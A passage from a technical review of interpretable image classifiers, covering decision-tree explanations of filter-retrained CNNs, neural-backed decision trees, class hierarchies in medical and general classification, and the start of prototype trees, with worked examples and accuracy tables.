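The new layers also contain a mask. The network finds the cell where a filter responds most strongly, multiplies the filter's map by the template for that cell and sets any negative results to zero. In the example, only the middle cell would keep a nonzero value. The network still uses the mask after training, on images of every category, so later layers never receive responses far from the peak.

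### How much the filters change

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a filter follows one part by measuring how much the distance from its peak response to landmarks such as the head varies between images. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its peak should stay at roughly the same distance from the head. On bird photographs, this variation fell from 0.137 of the image diagonal in an ordinary VGG-16 to 0.076 in the retrained one.

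However, the retrained network has an extra convolutional layer. In a follow-up, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, the same group (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also added a layer to the ordinary network, and its variation fell to 0.097. About two thirds of the improvement on birds therefore came with the extra layer, compared with about a third on a set of six animals.

The follow-up also separates the effect of the mask from that of the loss. On the six animals, a VGG-16 with the mask but no filter loss had a variation of 0.094, about the same as the 0.096 with both. The loss had a clearer effect on the share of a filter's response that falls inside the mask, raising it from 0.370 to 0.566. Even with the loss, the mask still has to remove over 40% of the response. Stable locations alone are therefore poor evidence that training taught the filter a single part, though using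 a mask is a legitimate way to build a part detector, since later layers receive only what passes through it.

Individual filters became more informative after retraining. When Zhang and colleagues used the peak response of a single filter to tell birds from random images, accuracy averaged 82.4% for the retrained VGG-16 and 72.1% for the ordinary one.

### Writing each score as a weighted sum

In networks like VGG-16, several fully connected layers lie between the last convolutional layer and the class scores. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hidden units replace negative results with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole stack behaves like a single weighted sum. For any one image, the category's logit y is therefore approximately

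y ≈ g · x + b

Here x holds one number per filter, its total response scaled by its usual strength. The vector g is the gradient, which describes how quickly the score changes with each filter's response, and b is whatever remains. The equation is approximate because it averages the gradient over all positions in a feature map. The researchers also rescale the equation so that g has length 1. Multiplying a filter's entry in g by its entry in x gives the filter's contribution to the score.

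Different images switch on different hidden units, so their gradients differ, and the tree groups images by these differences. In the simpler arrangement described at the start, where the network averages each feature map and applies one weighted sum, g would be the same for every image, so the tree would have no differences to group them by.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so an estimate based on it can be wrong about what would happen if a part disappeared. Suppose a score is the head response plus the wing response minus 1, but never below 0. If both responses are 0.8, the score is 0.6 and the head's contribution, estimated from the gradient, is 0.8. Removing the head would lower the score by only 0.6, because the score can't fall below 0.

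### Merging similar reasons

The algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with one leaf for each training image of the category, each holding that image's g, and makes every leaf a child of the root. It then repeatedly merges two of the root's children into a new node and places the pair beneath it.

Each merged node has its own formula, h(x) = w · x + b. To find w, the algorithm first takes the direction ḡ with the highest average cosine similarity to the gradients of the node's images. It then drops filters that matter little. A penalty on each filter it keeps limits the number of filters in the explanation, while a squared-error term keeps h(x) close to the network's scores.

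Two aims decide which nodes to merge. The tree should still give the category's images high scores compared with other images, and the root should have few children. The quantity to maximise is, up to a constant,

log E = Σ log P(xᵢ) − β × (number of the root's children)

where P(xᵢ) is the exponentiated score that the tree gives image i, divided by the total over all training images. The experiments use β = 1, so a merger is worthwhile only if it lowers the sum of log P by less than 1. At each step the algorithm picks the merger with the largest gain per image involved, and it stops when no merger would help. Like CART, it never revises an earlier choice.

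Here is a small example with three filters, for the head, wings and feet, and b = 0 for every image.

| Image | g (head, wings, feet) | x (head, wings, feet) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bird 1 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (2, 0.5, 1) | 2.2 |
| Standing bird 2 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1, 0.5, 2) | 2.2 |
| Flying bird | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 2.2 |

All three birds get the same score, but for different reasons. The gradients of the two standing birds have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while neither has a similarity above 0.48 with the gradient of the flying bird. Merging the standing birds gives ḡ = (0.71, 0, 0.71). The weighted sum is then 2.12 for both, and setting b to 0.08 restores the score of 2.2. Although the merged node reproduces the score exactly, it misstates the contributions for the first bird, attributing 1.41 to the head and 0.71 to the feet instead of 1.6 and 0.6.

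Adding the flying bird makes the distortion much worse. With all three filters kept, ḡ becomes (0.78, 0.31, 0.54), which makes the head appear to contribute 0.78 to the flying bird's score and the wings 0.62. The flying bird's own gradient gives contributions of 0.6 and 1.6. The weighted sums also diverge, to 2.26, 2.02 and 1.40, so no single b could restore all three scores.

To explain a new image, the network computes the image's gradient, g. The method then starts at the root and moves at each level to the child whose w is closest in direction to g. Because the route depends on the gradient and not on whether a part is visible, a reader can't retrace it by looking at the photograph, as they could with a question like "is there a wheel?".

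### Naming the filters

The researchers assigned part names after all the mergers. They named each filter by hand for one dataset, and for the others they chose the labelled part closest to where the filter responded across the images. They then added up the contributions of filters with the same name to show how much each part, such as the head, contributed.

For birds, every filter had to be named breast, forehead, nape or tail, so a filter that responded to feet would have been named breast or tail. As with CNN2DT, different names would not have changed the tree.

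Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that most of these filters may represent parts without an ordinary name, such as the region joining the torso and the tail. They named the filters of several networks by hand and labelled 75% of those in the horse network "torso". A breakdown by part groups all filters with the same name together, even if they respond to quite different areas of the torso.

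Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PICNN*, make the general criticism that methods of this kind still need a separate step to connect filters with concepts. They are right. The filter loss makes it more plausible that a filter stands for one thing in the network, but it does not supply a name for that thing.

### Accuracy and overlap in the experiments

The researchers tested the method on AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They used three image collections with labelled animal parts: 30 animal categories from ImageNet, six from PASCAL VOC, and 11,800 bird photographs treated as a single category. Each network had to tell one category from random images, which is much easier than choosing among many classes.

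Besides accuracy, they measured how well a node's filter contributions overlap with those from the image's own gradient. For each filter, they divided the smaller contribution by the larger, counting any contribution with the wrong sign as zero. In the example, the node for standing birds scores 1.41/1.6 = 0.88 on the first bird's head and 0.6/0.71 = 0.85 on its feet.

The table shows results for VGG-16. The tree's figures are for its second layer, the nodes directly below the root. The ordinary network's accuracy comes from Zhang and colleagues.

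| Images | Ordinary network | Retrained network | Tree | Nodes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 animals | 98.6% | 96.7% | 94.4% | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| 6 animals | 98.7% | 95.4% | 94.2% | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| Birds | 98.9% | 96.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 | 0.21 |

Comparing the tree only with the retrained network leaves out any accuracy lost in retraining. On the six animals, retraining raised the error rate from 1.3% to 4.6%. But the filter loss doesn't always reduce accuracy. When VGG-16 classified images as one of the six animals, its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%.

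The paper doesn't report fidelity, but fidelity can differ from the tree's accuracy by at most the network's error rate. On birds the error rate was 3.5%, so fidelity was between 88% and 95%. That is respectable for five nodes, although the method also uses the network's gradient to choose the node.

For VGG-M, the tree was more accurate than the network it explains, with 97.2% against 96.0% on birds. Zhi-Hua Zhou's argument about accuracy and fidelity implies that this higher accuracy does not make the tree a better explanation of the network.

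### The most readable layers are the least faithful

Lower layers of the tree have more nodes, and each node represents fewer images. The researchers tested a layer by removing everything above it and connecting its nodes directly to the root. The figures below are for VGG-16 on the 30 animals. "Score error" is the average error in the predicted score as a share of the range of scores.

| Layer | Nodes | Accuracy | Score error | Overlap |
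|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 89.0% | 0.064 | 0.30 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 88.6% | 0.049 | 0.52 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.034 | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8% | 0 | 1.00 |

The researchers say they are more interested in the general nodes near the root because these are compact. However, these nodes' descriptions of the filters match the image's own gradient least well. An overlap of 0.65 requires around 400 nodes for one category, which is too many for a useful summary.

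The overlap at the leaves is perfect by construction because each leaf stores one image's gradient. A new photograph has no leaf of its own, so the score of 1.00 applies only to images used to build the tree. The overlap in the other layers was probably measured on the same images, so it may be lower on new ones.

Overlaps of 0.21 to 0.23 near the root are weak support for any detailed claim about which filters mattered. A node could get the main filters right and still have a low overlap, because the method deliberately drops minor filters and each dropped filter that made any contribution counts as a complete mismatch. But the measure doesn't distinguish these mismatches from those caused by misjudging important filters. The other three networks did better, with second-layer overlaps between 0.33 and 0.47.

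Accuracy falls further down the tree even though overlap improves. The paper attributes this to the method looking for reasons shared by images of the category and mostly ignoring random ones. A specific leaf can describe its own bird well but be of little use for rejecting images of other things.

The results for whole parts look much better. The researchers switched off all the filters assigned to a part, ran the network again and compared the drop in score with the tree's estimate. On birds, the average error in the second layer was 0.013 of the mean score. The error was largest for the breast, at 0.028, and smallest for the forehead, at 0.004. This is the strongest test in the paper because it changes the network's activations instead of comparing two gradient-based calculations.

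The overlap for filters can be low even when the errors for parts are small. For example, if two head filters contribute 3 and 1 but the node attributes 1 and 3 to them, the overlap is one third for each filter, yet the total for the head is correct. Readers who care only about parts can accept this error.

The part errors still need some caution. The paper's formula averages the differences without taking absolute values, so an overestimate on one image can cancel an underestimate on another. An error of 0.013 is also small for a part that supplies a third of the score, but not for one that supplies 2%. The test switches off filters rather than parts of the picture, so the estimate for "breast" could still be accurate even if a "breast" filter actually responds to the feet.

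The paper describes the tree as an approximate explanation because the filter loss can tie a filter only roughly to a part, so some filters respond to unrelated things in difficult images, and because each node leaves out minor filters. The follow-up adds that the filter loss assumes one object per image and does not suit textures or early layers. With many categories, each would also get only a few filters. These limits rule out many uses for which people want explanations, such as classifying street scenes or materials.

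### Skip connections and later filter designs

Another limit is that the filter loss is incompatible with skip connections, according to *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*. Residual networks such as ResNet50 use these connections to add a layer's input to its output. Zhang and colleagues say this tends to mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map, and they left such networks out of their tests.

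Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried the filter loss on a residual network anyway. On the one-category task with six animals, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 97.8% to 93.3%, roughly tripling the error rate.

Shen's group, which shares a senior researcher with the original work, also criticises the old filters for covering only small, ball-like areas. This follows from the templates, whose values fall off equally in every direction. Their alternative sorts the filters into groups and uses the loss

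Loss = −Σ (similarity within a group ÷ similarity between the group and all filters)

where two filters are similar if their feature maps correlate across images. Nothing in this loss specifies a shape, so a group can represent a bird's head or a stretch of sky. ResNet-18 then reached 96.9%. The new loss isn't always better, however. When VGG-16 had to choose among the six animals, it gave 87.5%, compared with 91.6% for the old one.

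The tree could also use such filters, since the paper allows other ways of finding interpretable features. Treating each group as one variable would make the nodes shorter. It wouldn't completely solve the problem with skip connections, because ResNets usually have the simpler final step that gives every image the same g.

Other researchers have tied filters to classes instead of parts. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) add a gate during training that lets a filter's response through only for certain classes, then remove it afterwards. This works on residual networks with little change in accuracy, which rose from 91.7% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 69.8% to 67.8% on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues instead learn the probability that each filter belongs to each class, and train the network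 to classify an image using only the filters of its class.

These methods link each filter to its label during training, which addresses the complaint about naming filters afterwards. But the label is less informative, because a tree node that tests a "dog" filter shows that the network found evidence of a dog, not what the evidence was. Shen and colleagues similarly object that class-specific filters can't represent parts.

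More recently, *DisParQ* (2026) learned part concepts without part labels in vision foundation models, which are larger, general-purpose models trained on very large image collections. To measure how much a prediction depends on a part, the method removes that concept from the image's description and recomputes the class scores. The four largest contributions made up 56% to 100% of the total drop in the predicted class's logit. The output is a short list of parts and their weights, with no tree to organise them. Unlike the bird tree work, *DisParQ* also checked whether people could recognise the part each concept refers to. After seeing a concept's examples, people picked the matching region in a new image 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four regions.

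## Replacing the last layer with a tree over the classes

A builder can also leave the filters as they are and group the classes into a class hierarchy, a tree with one class at each leaf and a group of classes, such as "animal" or "vehicle", at each inner node. *NBDT* (2020), by Alvin Wan, Lisa Dunlap and colleagues, replaces a network's final layer with such a tree. This built-in tree, called a neural-backed decision tree (NBDT), loses very little accuracy compared with an ordinary network.

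### Grouping classes by their weights

NBDT groups classes by the similarity of their weights in the network's final layer, which has one row of weights per class. It scales every row to length 1, so that only the direction matters, and then applies agglomerative clustering. Each class starts as its own group, and the two most similar groups merge repeatedly until only one group remains. The sequence of merges forms the tree. This step needs only the weights of a trained network, without images or class names.

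Each leaf keeps the weights of its class. Each inner node gets the average of the weights of all the classes beneath it. If cat and dog are the only animals, then

n(animal) = (w(cat) + w(dog)) / 2

Different networks produce different trees. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) compare two trees for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The tree from a small network, ResNet10, groups cat, frog and airplane together. The tree from a larger WideResNet, which is about four percentage points more accurate, separates animals cleanly from vehicles. They conclude that a more accurate network gives a more interpretable tree. Two trees are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that the groups come from the network and not from a dictionary.

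### Routing an image

To classify an image, the model computes the feature vector as usual. At each node, it multiplies this vector by each child's weights to get a score for that child. A softmax then converts the scores into a probability for each branch.

Suppose an image has logits of 1.2 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 3.0 for car and −1.2 for truck, and the tree groups cat with dog and car with truck.

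| Node | Scores of its children | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Root | animal 1.1, vehicle 0.9 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Animal | cat 1.2, dog 1.0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| Vehicle | car 3.0, truck −1.2 | 0.985, 0.015 |

Hard routing takes the likelier branch at each node. It goes to "animal" and ends at "cat".

Soft routing follows every branch and multiplies the probabilities along each path. "Cat" gets 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 and "car" gets 0.45 × 0.985 = 0.44, so the prediction is "car". The ordinary final layer would also have predicted "car", with a probability of 0.76.

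### What a node can see

The root's score for "animal" is the feature vector F multiplied by an average of two rows of weights, which is the same as the average of the two logits:

n(animal) · F = (w(cat) · F + w(dog) · F) / 2 = (1.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.1

An appendix to *NBDT* gives the general version of this equation. The logits are enough to run the whole tree, so the tree adds no new feature to the network. It has no detector for fur or wheels, and it detects animals only through the scores for cat and dog.

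All the nodes in an NBDT share one neural network, which computes the logits. Each node then averages logits and compares the averages. Wan and colleagues describe each node in their explainer as containing a neural network, which is true only in the sense that the node needs the shared network's logits. They also point out that a tree whose root connects directly to every leaf is the ordinary final layer. Any difference between an NBDT and a plain classifier therefore has to come from the averaging or from extra training.

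Averaging can discard useful information. In the example, "car" has by far the highest logit, but "truck" has such a low one that vehicles have the lower average at the root. Summing the ordinary probabilities within each group would avoid this, giving 0.77 for vehicles and 0.23 for animals. If every node compared summed probabilities, soft routing would reproduce the ordinary classifier exactly, because the probability of "vehicle" times the probability of "car" among vehicles is the probability of "car". Such a tree would need no retraining, but it would only rearrange the existing output and so reveal nothing new about the network.

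Averages have one advantage over sums of probabilities. A node with two children compares two weighted sums of the features, so its decision corresponds to a single direction in feature space, much like one of the probes that Chyung and colleagues trained. Researchers can study this direction and strengthen it through training.

The problem with averages grows with the number of classes. Suppose the root divides 100 classes into two groups of 50, and the correct class has a logit 10 points above all the others, which are equal. An ordinary softmax would give the correct class a probability close to 1. At the root, however, this lead raises the group's average by only 0.2, so the correct branch gets a probability of 0.55. The branch can get a high probability only if the other 49 classes in the group also score higher than the classes outside it.

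### The tree supervision loss

Ordinary training doesn't encourage that pattern. It pushes the correct class ahead of the rest, and the order of the rest barely matters once their probabilities are small. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues therefore train the network with an additional term, the tree supervision loss. The full formula is

Loss = β × (−log P_network(y)) + ω × (−log P_tree(y))

where y is the true class, P_network is the probability from the ordinary softmax and P_tree is the product of probabilities along the path to y. The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training, because the rows of class weights mean little at first. The weight β shrinks. The paper's main text and its appendix describe these weights differently, so anyone reproducing the results should check the released code.

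If the image in the example shows a car, the tree's term is −log 0.44, or 0.81. Nearly all of it comes from the root, where the correct branch had a probability of only 0.45. Training can reduce this term by raising the average score for vehicles, which includes the score for "truck". With equal weights on both terms, the tree's term pushes the truck score up over twenty times as hard as the ordinary term pushes it down, so the network learns to give "truck" a higher score for this image.

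Repeating this over many images makes the scores of grouped classes rise and fall together. The change can happen in the features, for example if earlier layers learn to respond more strongly to whatever cars and trucks share. It can also happen in the final layer, if the weights for "car" and "truck" become more alike. The loss doesn't depend on which of these happens, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

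According to the abstract of *NBDT*, the extra training also improves the original network's accuracy by up to 2%. Since the usual final layer and the tree use the same logits, a builder can run the retrained network with either one and count how often they disagree.

### Names from WordNet

The clustering produces groups without names, so Wan, Dunlap and colleagues name them using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general, so that "cat" leads up to "carnivore", "mammal" and "animal". A program labels each inner node with the most specific WordNet ancestor shared by all the classes beneath it. For the group of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the label is "carnivore".

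The procedure uses only the class names, not images, activations or weights. The label "carnivore" is therefore based on the fact that cats and dogs are both carnivores, not on anything the network learned. The network may have grouped them because both have fur, or because both appear on sofas in photographs.

WordNet often has no suitable word for a visual group. If a network groups birds with planes because both appear against the sky, their nearest shared ancestor in WordNet is a very general word, such as "object". Wan and colleagues found that the nodes' decisions depended on context, shape and colour as well as on the type of object, while WordNet organises things only by type. They could name every node for CIFAR-10 but only some of the nodes for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

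Wan, Dunlap and colleagues' software invents an identifier for any class whose name isn't in WordNet, according to its documentation, *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*. Training goes ahead as before, but later steps can't give the affected nodes a meaning.

### Whether a group of classes is a concept

*NBDT* claims in its abstract that the method "forces the model to learn high-level concepts". This is partly true. After training with the loss, the network must separate animals from vehicles at the root, even in new pictures, for the tree to stay accurate. A surrogate tree can include a node that the network never uses, but an NBDT can't, because its prediction depends on the decisions at its nodes.

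However, the loss would work the same way on any grouping. If the tree grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, training would also push the network to separate those groups, and with enough features it might succeed, even though "cat or truck" is not a concept. Success at a node therefore shows that the network can separate two sets of classes, but not that it recognises what the members of a set have in common.

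The tree's accuracy before the extra training gives some indication of whether the groups were already present in the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, an ordinary ResNet18 reached 75.92% accuracy. Replacing its final layer with a tree, without the tree supervision loss, reduced this to 61.93%. With the loss, the tree reached 77.09%. The groups were derived from the original network's weights, but its scores did not separate them well enough to support a decision at each node. For CIFAR-100, the extra training largely created the separation that the nodes rely on, and the tree explains the retrained network, not the original one.

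A fair test of a label like "animal" requires pictures of animals outside the training classes, and Wan and colleagues ran such tests.

### Accuracy

The first four rows of results below come from large networks and soft routing. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images | Network | Ordinary final layer | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% |
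| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |

The tree lowers accuracy by at most 0.63 points, and on CIFAR-100 it raises accuracy by 0.88. But the ordinary networks in the table didn't have the extra training, which can also improve the usual final layer. The gain therefore doesn't show that making a series of decisions is more accurate than comparing all the classes at once.

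Other published figures for the same method differ slightly. For ImageNet, the software documentation gives 75.13% and the explainer 75.30%, both lower than the 76.60% in the paper's final version. For TinyImageNet with ResNet18, the paper gives 64.23% in its main results and 63.77% in two appendix tables. The ordinary network's accuracy, 64.13%, lies between these two figures, so it is safest to treat the tree and the network as about equally accurate.

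Wan and colleagues also report a lead of 3.25 points over the best earlier tree method on CIFAR-10, a deep neural decision forest that scored 94.32%. However, their tree used WideResNet, while the forest used ResNet18. On ResNet18, the NBDT scored 94.82%, only half a point more than the forest. The lead on TinyImageNet is large even on the same network, with about 64% for the NBDT and 44.56% for the forest.

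### The loss matters more than the shape of the tree

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues compared their induced tree, built from class weights, with three alternatives. One used WordNet's hierarchy. Another was a classic decision tree, grown on the network's features using information gain, which measures how much a split reduces the mixture of classes. The last used OC1, an algorithm that builds oblique trees, where each node tests a weighted sum of features. All results are for ResNet18.

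| Final step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Induced tree, with the loss | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Induced tree, without the loss | 94.38% | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| WordNet tree | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Information-gain tree | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| OC1 tree | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

Almost any tree works with ten classes, but the choice matters a great deal with 100 or 200, as expected from the arithmetic of averages. OC1 does worst, probably because it has to fit hundreds of weights at every node and few images reach the lower nodes.

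Without the loss, the induced tree is less accurate than the information-gain tree on both of the harder datasets, so the table doesn't prove that clustering the weights finds the best tree. The induced tree's advantage comes from training the network to suit it, which isn't done for a tree grown on fixed features. The software can also generate a random hierarchy, and a random tree trained with the same loss would be the natural control for measuring how much the grouping matters.

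The comparison with WordNet is more informative about the grouping. The induced tree scores about three points higher than the WordNet tree on CIFAR-100 and four points higher on TinyImageNet. *NBDT* attributes this to WordNet grouping classes by meaning rather than appearance. WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes, but photographs of birds and planes often share a sky background.

A WordNet tree has a proper name at every node because it is built from named categories, but it fits the network less well than the induced tree. The induced tree fits better partly because it can use groups that WordNet has no word for. A builder who wants both names and a better fit could start from the induced tree and have people name its nodes after looking at images, though this raises the usual doubts about names added afterwards.

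### One path or many

The NBDT software prints each prediction with the decisions that led to it. For one photograph of a cat, it gives "animal" at 99.47%, "chordate" at 99.20%, "carnivore" at 99.42% and "cat" at 99.86%. This reads as a chain of reasoning, and under hard routing the prediction does depend only on these decisions, because each one rules out every class on the other branch.

Soft routing is usually more accurate, as the results in the software documentation show.

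| Images | Soft routing | Hard routing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.57% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.87% | 82.21% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.66% | 64.39% |
| ImageNet | 75.13% | 74.79% |

The gain comes from cases like the car in the example, where a node near the root slightly favors the wrong branch. Soft routing can still reach the correct leaf, because that leaf keeps most of its probability. Wan and colleagues remark that, oddly, both kinds of routing worked best on networks trained with the soft version of the loss.

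The recovery complicates the explanation. In the example, the prediction is "car", so the software would print the path through "vehicle", even though the root gave "animal" the higher probability. The path also leaves out the animal node, which helped decide the result. Suppose the logits for cat and dog were 2.2 and 0 instead of 1.2 and 1.0. Their average would still be 1.1, so the probabilities at the root and the vehicle node wouldn't change. But "cat" would now have a probability of 0.90 among animals and 0.49 overall, more than the 0.44 for "car", and the prediction would become "cat". The original prediction was "car" partly because the model split the animal probability almost evenly between cat and dog, which the path "vehicle, car" doesn't show.

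For many images this doesn't matter. If the leaf's total probability is above 0.5, so is every probability along its path. In a tree with two branches per node, hard routing would then reach the same leaf, and no other leaf can have a higher total. In the cat photograph, the leaf's total is about 0.98. A builder can use soft routing and show a single path only when the leaf's total is above 0.5. For the remaining images, showing the two or three most likely paths with their probabilities would be more honest.

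Even with hard routing, the network computes every logit before the first comparison at the root. An explanation such as "first it decided this was an animal" therefore describes the order of decisions in the tree, not the order of the network's computation.

### Segmentation

*SegNBDT* (Wan, Ho and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to segmentation, where a network assigns a class to each pixel. These networks end with a small filter for each class that computes the same weighted sum at every position. The filter's weights correspond to a row in an ordinary final layer, so the clustering and averaging work unchanged.

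The tree lost more accuracy here than in classification. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it scored 79.01%, compared with 81.12% for the original network. It lost 3.42 points on Pascal-Context, a general collection, and 3.73 on pictures of people. With a smaller network on Cityscapes, hard and soft routing scored nearly the same, at 67.33% and 67.53%.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier trees, NBDTs, don't connect their rules to anything in the image, so "animal or vehicle" is only a hypothesis about what a node does. A node that separates cars from people could work by detecting cars or by detecting people, and the tree would look the same in both cases.

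To find out, they removed one part of an object at a time and measured how far the node's accuracy fell. They scrambled the part's pixels instead of blanking them out, because a blank patch still shows the outline of the missing object. For the node that separates cars from everything else, removing doors lowered accuracy the most in total, and removing headlights lowered it the most relative to their size. Wheels and windows, which other vehicles also have, mattered less. "Headlight" is closer to a concept in this report's sense than "car" is, and they found it by altering the image rather than from the class names.

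Scrambling doesn't remove an object completely, though. Scrambling all the pixels of every car lowered the network's accuracy on cars only from 53.1% to 32.4%, so the network could still use the outline, the colours or the surrounding road. A score for wheels might be low partly because a scrambled wheel still looks enough like a wheel.

### Trees designed by doctors

In medicine, the useful groups are often known in advance. *Me-NDT* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a tree based on anatomy to classify types of bleeding in brain scans. One inner node groups three types of bleeding in the brain tissue, and another groups two types near the skull.

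Their nodes also differ in that each has its own layer of weights, which a node loss trains to detect whether any bleeding of the node's kind is present. A path loss trains the product of the probabilities of a node and its parent. The "near the skull" node is therefore a separate detector and can pick up evidence that the scores for the individual types miss. Its labels follow from the anatomical grouping, so it is trained to detect what its name describes.

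The tree had an F1 score of 0.803, or 0.805 when Fu and colleagues kept an ordinary classification loss alongside it, compared with 0.797 for the VGG16 network they started from. The improvement is small, but the model is also much smaller, with about 17 million parameters instead of 134 million. They report that the method also beat their baselines on chest radiographs. These results are a reasonable case for using a doctor's grouping where one exists, since it didn't reduce accuracy and it gives the nodes names that doctors already use.

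Ponzio, Descombes and Ambrosetti (2023), in *Improving CNNs classification with pathologist-based expertise*, went further and trained a separate CNN for each decision. Their tree sorts kidney tumours into four types. A pathologist chose the order of the decisions, so the tree first divides the tumours into two pairs of similar types and then separates the types within each pair. Its average accuracy was 95%, compared with 81% for a single CNN. Two trees built from the same kind of CNNs but arranged differently reached only 69% and 67%.

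The arrangement seems to matter a lot judging by these figures, but the study had 91 patients, and only six of them had the rarest type. Misclassifying one of those six lowers the average by at least four points. The pathologist's tree made five mistakes, and the single CNN made nine.

If the two pairs of types receive similar shares of a patient's image tiles, the model skips the decision between them and uses the later classifiers directly. Without this rule, accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Like soft routing, the rule prevents an early mistake for some patients, but a reader can see when the model has used it.

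### Later models with class hierarchies

Many recent models use a class hierarchy without presenting it as an explanation. *HCL-FF* (2026) borrows NBDT's clustering of class weights to produce coarse labels for training a network. *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026) groups the signs of an old Latin shorthand by clustering the features of an ordinary classifier. In both cases the groups consist of classes that a network represents similarly, and nobody has to name them.

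Other models take the hierarchy from experts and train an output for each level. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) predicts the class, order, family, genus and species of microscopic algae with five linked outputs. The best guess at each level restricts the choices at the next, which amounts to hard routing. This is meant to ensure that a wrong answer is at least a close relative of the right one. *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) trains coarse and fine outputs together and adds a loss term that penalizes inconsistency between them.

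### Whether a hierarchy improves a classifier

If a hierarchy made networks more accurate, builders would have a reason to use one even without the explanation. The results are mixed.

The most favourable results come from *When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026). Its loss gives the network an output for every group as well as every class, and computes a group's probability by adding up its members' probabilities. It also spreads the training label up the tree. For a picture of a car, one setting gives 0.6 of the label to "car", 0.24 to "vehicle" and 0.16 to the root. Because the method adds probabilities, a group can never score lower than one of its members, which avoids the problem with the car and the truck.

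They trained six kinds of network on three datasets. Their loss gave higher accuracy than the ordinary one in 15 of the 18 combinations, with an average gain of 4.66 points over all 18. All three exceptions used ResNet-34. Gains averaged about one point on CIFAR-100 and over six on the aircraft and bird datasets, where the hierarchies are deeper.

Some of this improvement has little to do with the hierarchy. Ordinary label smoothing, a much simpler change that spreads a little of each label evenly over all the classes, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on birds from 59.07% to 71.47%. Training with the new loss gave 67.90% without smoothing and 73.15% with it. The hierarchy therefore added less than two points to label smoothing alone on ResNet-50, though it added over four on ResNet-18.

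Chan and colleagues also trained only a final layer on top of a large network with fixed features. Accuracy on aircraft rose from 53.91% to 58.97%, and on CIFAR-100 from 96.62% to 96.90%. Since the features couldn't change, the whole gain came from better weights in the last layer. An improvement from NBDT's loss therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network has learned new features for "animal" or "vehicle".

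Other comparisons show smaller gains or none. In *Hier-COS* (2025), earlier hierarchy-aware methods have accuracies from 73.30% to 80.71% on aircraft, compared with 79.57% for ordinary training. In *Arbor* (2026), a flat classifier reached 83.6% on aircraft and one trained with a hierarchical loss reached 83.0%. When 90% of the training images on CIFAR-100 had only coarse labels, the flat classifier still scored higher, 88.8% to 85.9%, although a hierarchy should help in that setting. *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018) found that a hierarchy improved accuracy on ImageNet and birds but only sped up training on CIFAR-100, and suggested that a hierarchy based on meaning may not match visual similarity.

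Whether the hierarchy must be sensible seems to depend on the task. *SEAL* (2025) uses coarse labels to help a model discover unlabelled categories. Its accuracy on birds fell from 66.2% to 51.2% when half of the coarse labels were random, and to 30.3% when all of them were. In this task, the model depends on the groups to organise unfamiliar images, so wrong groups cause errors.

High accuracy in a network trained on a class hierarchy is poor evidence that the groups in the hierarchy correspond to anything the network has learned. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) trained networks with hierarchical losses, then repeated the training with the classes shuffled around the tree. Shuffling made the mistakes worse, as measured by distance in the hierarchy, but in several settings the networks were more accurate with the shuffled tree than with the real one.

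## Building a tree whose nodes look for learned image patches

Each node of a ProtoTree has its own detector for something in the image, whereas the nodes of a neural-backed decision tree only compare averages of class scores. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) gave each node a prototype, a learned vector that the node compares with every part of the image. The image goes right if some part is close to the prototype and left otherwise. The tree itself makes the prediction, and each node is labelled with a patch from a training photograph.

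The tree is meant to distinguish very similar classes, such as species of bird, and training needs only the class labels. In one example, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a Scarlet Tanager.

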